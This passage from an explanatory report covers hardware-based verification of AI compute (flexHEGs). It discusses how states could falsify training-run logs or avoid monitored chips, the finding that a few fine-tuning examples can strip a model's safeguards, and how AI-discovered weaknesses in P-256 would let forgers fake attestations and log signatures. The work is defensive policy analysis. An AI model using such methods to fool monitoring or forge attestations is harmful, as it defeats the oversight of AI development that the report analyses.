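This works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips, but much less well against a false statement about a training run, which might need only one. A guarantee processor under the attacker's control could receive a model with a log of 10^27 operations and pass it on with a log showing 10^25. Inspectors would then have to detect the false log by comparing it with other chips' logs or the data centre's electricity use. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to work alongside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage.

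### Chips outside the scheme

A state could also avoid flexHEGs by training on chips that lack them. At the speed and utilization assumed above, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw 32 megawatts, which is hard but not impossible to hide. Petrie and colleagues propose that international monitors watch the factories that make advanced chips and register every powerful chip. This would do little about chips already sold, and a state with its own factories could gradually leave the agreement by returning to making chips without flexHEGs.

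Whether a state would want to break an agreement depends on what it expects to gain. Petrie and colleagues report that in a simple model an agreement is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. By a rough calculation, if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking it is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. But governments would have to guess all three numbers, and one that thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny has much less reason to keep the agreement.

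Some dangerous work needs very little computation. Gomes cites research in which training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise a model's safeguards. A limit near 10^26 operations would not catch training that small. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most computationally demanding AI development, unless the most capable models never leave flexHEG devices. A guarantee processor also cannot determine whether someone searching for flaws in a program plans to repair or exploit them.

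### Who writes the rules

If one government could sign new rules alone, it could switch off its rivals' data centres. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest requiring signatures from k of n parties. With five states and a threshold of four, no three can impose a rule on the others, but any two can block a new rule or the repair of a security flaw. If the chips need a new licence every three months and the same threshold applies, two states could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

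One remedy is a minimum set of permissions that nobody can revoke, so that a chip without a licence still runs at reduced speed. But if this minimum set has a security flaw, nobody can fix it without the owners' cooperation. The reduced speed is also hard to set, because a high minimum makes the rules easy to ignore and a very low one is little better than a shutdown.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be seriously abused. They reply that one state would find it hard to use the rules for its own political ends if several rival states had to approve them, and that flexHEGs used only for verification give governments no new coercive power. The first reply is fairly strong as long as the states remain rivals, but requiring their approval does not protect people from something all the governments want, such as monitoring dissidents' use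 of AI. The second does not account for how much easier flexHEGs would make it to collect information. A government can already demand records from a data centre, but it would probably demand far more if every chip could produce a signed answer automatically.

Petrie and colleagues count it as an advantage that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon the rules on their own, but this would also make a bad rule hard to remove. They argue that governments frightened enough to adopt such a system would impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs would make that oversight more private and more open to inspection. That is plausible for an agreement between states that can each examine the design and veto changes, but countries and companies that only buy the chips would be bound by rules they had no part in writing.

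## Elliptic-curve weaknesses found by AI in 2026 and what they do to attestation and signed logs

A flexHEG's statement about a training run, a server's attestation and the top value of a certificate log all carry digital signatures. These signatures prove nothing if someone other than the key's owner can produce them. The TEE.fail researchers stole keys from a machine they had physical access to, and the DigiNotar intruder got the company's own equipment to sign. A mathematical flaw in a signature scheme would let a forger compute the private key from the public one without access to the hardware. In 2026 AI models found flaws in a signature scheme that nobody used yet, and then in cryptography that protects the internet.

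### HAWK and AES in July

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview had developed with little human help.

The first attack was on HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for new post-quantum signature schemes. HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising that two different descriptions refer to the same lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. The model found one. This cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The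 model found it in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

The second attack was on AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted data, including the memory of Intel's servers. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. In an attack on a 7-round version, the model replaced a step that required trying 256 values. The replacement took some extra computing, but the attack still became 200 to 800 times faster overall. It requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) texts of the attacker's choice, which is impossible in practice.

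Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, calls the HAWK result a meaningful break. Breaking HAWK-512 was meant to take 2^128 operations and now takes at most 2^108, perhaps as few as 2^81. He sees no threat to AES, and finds it more telling that the model found no attack on the full cipher. He also expects hash functions to hold, because their designers try to remove every pattern that would allow a simpler description of the calculation, whereas most public-key schemes, including signatures, are built on a clean mathematical structure that an attacker can study. Matthew Green argues similarly in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

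By December, Aumasson's broader forecast that language models would not break any established scheme looked less likely to hold. The argument about structure has held up better, since the December findings appear to concern public-key cryptography. That argument matters a good deal for tamper-evident records, which need a hash function as well as signatures.

### The December announcements

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory also asks them to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography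 now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to move faster the same day.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so patching software would not remove them. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses and that the public faces no immediate threat. They did not name an algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years.

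Outsiders therefore have to take the finding partly on trust, but they don't have to rely only on the two companies' word. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, said the discovery was new and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

A separate announcement in the same week caused some confusion. Anthropic had published research on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards for key agreement and signing. The company said it had no practical attack, but Otto quotes it as being "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. NIST assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards.

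### The evidence that it is P-256

Most press reports name elliptic curves, particularly P-256 (a standard curve that uses 256-bit numbers), but the evidence is indirect.

The NSA's advisory, quoted in Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026), lists several kinds of algorithm to look out for, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Filippo Valsorda, who proposed the cheaper design for certificate logs, read the list as a warning about 256-bit curves. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but that he did not know the details. He added that cryptographers call a scheme broken even when it is only weaker than designed. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in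 November. One of the newspaper's sources said that only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography seemed to be affected.

On 3 December, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities (CAs) that sign with P-256. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, points out that Google may simply be following the NSA, which has left P-256 off its approved list since 2015.

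That explanation does not quite fit, because the NSA's older list also rules out RSA keys shorter than 3,072 bits, and Chrome will keep accepting CAs with 2,048-bit RSA keys. Google also runs the CA with the most certificates to move. P-256 is therefore the most likely candidate, although nobody with direct knowledge has publicly confirmed it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who says his company was briefed, advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

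### What it should cost to break a P-256 key

On an elliptic curve, a private key is a number d, and the public key Q is a fixed point G added to itself d times. Computing Q from d is easy. To go backwards without exploiting any special weakness, an attacker picks random numbers a and b, computes the point a·G + b·Q, and repeats this until two different pairs lead to the same point. With a curve of only n = 23 points, the attacker might find:

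```
3·G + 2·Q  =  5·G + 5·Q
3 + 2d     =  5 + 5d                              (mod 23)
d          =  (3 − 5) / (5 − 2)  =  −2 × 8  =  7  (mod 23)
```

Dividing by 3 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 8. The search takes about √n tries, where n is the number of points. P-256 has about 2^256 points, so the generic attack takes about 2^128 operations, as many as finding a collision in SHA-256.

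This figure assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved. In August 2025 Wang and colleagues argued that cryptography holds against any intelligence if its assumptions are true. That is correct but offers little reassurance, because a more capable attacker may discover that an assumption is false.

How much the new weakness lowers the cost is not public. kjfriedo (2026), in *Anthropic a OpenAI potvrdili slabiny eliptických kriviek*, a reader's contribution to the Czech site Root.cz, reports that experts lean towards a guess by the cryptographer Alfred Menezes that the number of operations has fallen from the square root of n to its cube root:

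| Curve | Generic attack | If Menezes's guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2^128 | About 2^85 |
| P-384 | 2^192 | About 2^128 |

This would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384 for now, because P-384 would then be about as strong as P-256 was supposed to be. At 10^18 operations a second, 2^85 operations take about 15 months. Only a very large specialised computer could work that fast, and it would recover one key at a time. That would fit Whitehouse's description of such attacks as "the domain of national security", but it is still a guess.

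### Which systems rely on which signatures

If the weakness is limited to P-256, it affects some of the systems in the earlier cases much more than others. The systems' signature schemes are listed in the makers' published formats and the log specifications. The key that the TEE.fail researchers took from an Intel server is for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme.

| System | Signature scheme |
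|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX attestation | ECDSA with P-256, for both the reports and the certificates behind them |
| AMD SEV-SNP attestation | ECDSA with P-384 for the reports, RSA with 4,096 bits for AMD's root certificates |
| NVIDIA Hopper GPU attestation | ECDSA with P-384 |
| Website certificate logs | ECDSA with P-256 in practice, although the 2013 specification also allows RSA |
| Sigstore | Usually ECDSA with P-256 for the publisher's short-lived key, and P-384 for Sigstore's certificate authority |

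An attack that works only on P-256 would undermine Intel's attestations and the certificate logs, but not AMD's or NVIDIA's attestations. An attack on elliptic curves of every size would affect everything in the table except AMD's root certificates and any log with an RSA key. Apple requires attestation from two independent vendors for components on Google Cloud that could leak user data. This protects against a forger only if the two vendors' signatures use different mathematics, or at least curves of different sizes.

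### What a forger could do

If an attacker could work out any P-256 private key, but only at great expense, the most valuable target on Intel's side would be the key Intel uses to certify its processors. With that key, the attacker could issue certificates for processors that do not exist and sign reports describing any software.

This is worse than the theft of one server's key in TEE.fail, because Intel can revoke a single server's certificate, but revoking the certifying key would invalidate the certificates of all the genuine processors that depend on it. A list of approved machines would not help much, because the forger can copy an approved machine's identifier into a false certificate.

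To fool a browser, a forger needs a certificate with a CA's signature and signed timestamps from several logs. If both the CA and the logs use P-256, the forger can produce all of these without submitting the certificate to a log. The domain's owner would not find the forged certificate in the logs, and only an audit of certificates encountered on the web could reveal it.

A forger could also sign a false top value in a log operator's name, creating a split view without the operator's help. A monitor that had saved the original value would detect the difference at once, but a newcomer could not tell which signed value was the operator's. Witnesses would help the newcomer only if their own signatures were still secure, and many witnesses use Ed25519, which also relies on a 256-bit curve.

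The forger can't make a different certificate fit the tree whose top value the monitor saved, because that would require breaking the hash function. So the damage falls mainly on new evidence, and on old signatures that nobody can date:

| Evidence | Once signatures can be forged, but the hash function holds |
|---|---|
| New attestation report | Proves nothing |
| Signature on new firmware or a new AI model | Proves nothing, unless the user has the right hash from another source |
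| New top value of a log | Proves nothing by itself |
| Old top value that many people saved | Still holds, along with proofs that a record is in that tree |
| Old signature with no independent date | Doubtful, since someone may have forged it recently |
| Hash printed in a newspaper | Still holds |
| Receipt with an HMAC | Still holds for anyone who trusts the holders of its secret key |

Someone who recorded a phone's encrypted traffic last year may be able to read it later, although a forged signature can't deceive the phone once the connection has finished. Connections usually use elliptic curves to establish their keys, so a prompt to a private AI service could become readable even if the attestation was genuine at the time. Slashdot's summary mentions American officials' fear that China will eventually decrypt data it has stolen over some 15 years. Google urges websites to add ML-KEM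 to the key exchange, which protects new connections but not existing recordings.

### Why websites can change quickly

After 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning if a site's certificate chain includes a P-256 CA key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge and WebView2 to Distrust P-256 CA Certificate Chains* (2026) gives the same date for Edge and for WebView2, the component that displays web pages inside Windows programs. Mozilla is also moving Firefox away from P-256 but has set no date, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

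Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys, which belong to eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's programme. About a quarter of current website certificates depend on them. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, explains that it chose P-256 because the smaller curve made connections faster. P-384 seemed to offer no extra protection, since everyone expected a quantum computer to break both curves together. The choice was sensible against the quantum threat, but people did not plan for an advance in ordinary mathematics that would affect one curve more than the other.

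Most sites will not notice the change, even though fifteen weeks is very little time. More than 99% of the affected certificates expire before the deadline, and servers will usually fetch the replacements automatically. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) gives three reasons why the web can move so fast: browser makers can set a date and enforce it, certificates are short-lived, and every browser already accepts the alternatives.

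Chrome's rule does not apply to a website's own key for now. Hurst infers from this that Google thinks the attack is expensive, since a single CA key can issue certificates for any site and is worth far more to an attacker than a website's key. The rule does not cover the logs' P-256 keys either, but starting with CA keys still seems right because a forger who can sign for a log needs a CA's signature before a browser will accept a certificate.

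### Keys fixed in chips

Hardware has none of the web's three advantages. A chip maker stores its public key for secure boot, or a hash of the key, in read-only memory or in fuses that nobody can reset, so that an intruder cannot substitute another key. The code that checks signatures is often in read-only memory too. If the signature scheme fails, the maker cannot replace the key or that code. A forger who works out the maker's private key can sign firmware that every chip of that model will accept.

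Attestation keys are easier to replace in some designs. An AMD processor derives its attestation key from a secret inside the chip, so new firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from the same secret, and AMD would issue a certificate for the new key. However, the chip uses the fixed key to check the signature on that firmware. The repair therefore depends on the fixed key's signature scheme still being secure, because otherwise a forger could install firmware that leaks the secret.

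NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) discusses how to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without interrupting operations. Chip designers have to plan for this before manufacture, for example by including a second public key for a different kind of signature. Owners of existing equipment can only replace it or restrict who can send it firmware. The problem is worst for industrial controllers, because they stay in service for decades. A flexHEG would have a similar problem, because it accepts new rules only with the right signatures.

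The official timetables are slower than Chrome's. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order gives other important federal systems until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum key agreement and until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. A server bought in 2026 could easily still be running in 2031.

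### Signatures that need only a hash function

The NSA has approved LMS and XMSS for signing firmware (Stern, 2026). Both are hash-based signature schemes, so their security does not depend on elliptic curves, factoring or lattices.

The basic idea dates from the 1970s. To be able to sign a single bit, the signer picks two random secrets, x0 and x1, and publishes their hashes. To sign 0 the signer reveals x0, and to sign 1 reveals x1:

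```
published in advance     H(x0)     H(x1)
signature on 0           x0
anyone can check         the hash of x0 matches the first published value
```

To change the 0 to a 1, a forger must find an input that hashes to H(x1). Signing a 256-bit hash this way takes 256 pairs of secrets, and the signature is 256 × 32 bytes, or 8 kilobytes. Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature, because signing a second message would reveal both secrets in some pairs. LMS and XMSS shorten the signatures and combine many one-time keys in a Merkle tree, whose top value is the long-term public key. A tree with 20 levels provides about a million signatures.

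The signer must keep track of which keys it has used, even after restoring a backup. This is a burden for a busy web server but manageable for a firmware maker that signs a few releases a year or a time-stamping service that signs once an hour. A million signatures would last the time-stamping service more than a century.

### Sealing an old record again

Haber and Stornetta's remedy for a failing hash function, stamping old certificates again before the function breaks, also works for a failing signature scheme. Suppose an engineer inspected a turbine in 2024 and signed the report D with a P-256 key. In December 2026 the plant's owner has a time-stamping service seal the report, the old signature s and the engineer's certificate c with a hash-based signature:

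```
2024    s = Sign( engineer's P-256 key,  H(D) )
2026    T = Sign( service's hash-based key,  H(D || s || c) || "December 2026" )
```

In 2028 the turbine fails, and by then, let us suppose, a well-equipped attacker can forge P-256 signatures. The insurer objects that the owner could have forged the inspection report after the accident. An expert can answer the objection in four steps:

1. Check T with the service's hash-based public key. The signature is good, so the service sealed something in December 2026.
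2. Hash D, s and c together. The result matches the hash in T, so these exact files existed by then.
3. Check s with the engineer's public key. It is a valid signature on D.
4. Ask whether anyone could have forged s by December 2026. If not, the engineer's key signed the report.

If the owner had waited until 2028, the new seal would show only that s existed at a time when people could already forge it. The seal has to predate the time when forgery first became possible, which may be earlier than any announcement. Step 4 is therefore the weak one, because Anthropic reportedly found the weakness in October 2026, and nobody can rule out that a government found it earlier. This hardly matters for a turbine report, since a state with such an ability would have better uses for it, but it might matter a great deal for evidence in a dispute between states.

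The new seal also can't repair what was already wrong in 2024, such as a stolen key or an inspection that never took place. The service should publish its hashes so that it can't put a false date on T without being noticed.

Resealing a large archive takes little work. The owner can put a million old records into one Merkle tree and have the service sign only the top value. Each record then needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Some records don't need resealing, such as a trial protocol whose hash was printed in a newspaper, because the printed hash proves its date even if signatures can be forged.

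### SHA-1 and the failure of a hash function

The new seal depends on a hash function, and hash functions have failed before. Cryptographers described the first shortcut to a SHA-1 collision in 2005, but it took too many operations to carry out. In February 2017, researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 value, after about 2^63 operations. In its July post, Anthropic mentions a further small improvement, less than tenfold, in attacks on SHA-1.

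In the 2017 attack, the researchers made both files themselves and could not have matched someone else's existing file. The risk after 2017 therefore came from authors who prepared two versions of a document. A landlord could write one lease with a rent of 1,000 and another with a rent of 10,000, get the tenant to sign the first and later produce the second. An inspection report was still safe if its author had not prepared a second version. A broken signature scheme is more dangerous in this respect because a stranger can forge a signature on a document that the supposed signer never saw.

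Anyone who reseals a SHA-1 record has to hash the document itself, not just its old hash. Let A and B be the landlord's two leases:

```
wrong    SHA-256( SHA-1(A) )  =  SHA-256( SHA-1(B) )     the new seal fits both leases
right    SHA-256( A )         ≠  SHA-256( B )            the new seal fits only one
```

Even the right version must come before anyone can make collisions. Afterwards, the landlord could choose which lease to reseal.

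The first SHA-1 collision appeared twelve years after the first published attack and more than three years after NIST had disallowed SHA-1 for signatures. All the attacks were in the open literature, so archivists could track how much computation a collision required and decide when to act. For the 2026 weaknesses, only the companies and the governments they briefed know how much computation an attack requires. Since archivists can't tell how close a practical attack is, they have good reason to reseal P-256 records now, particularly because one new signature can cover a million of them.
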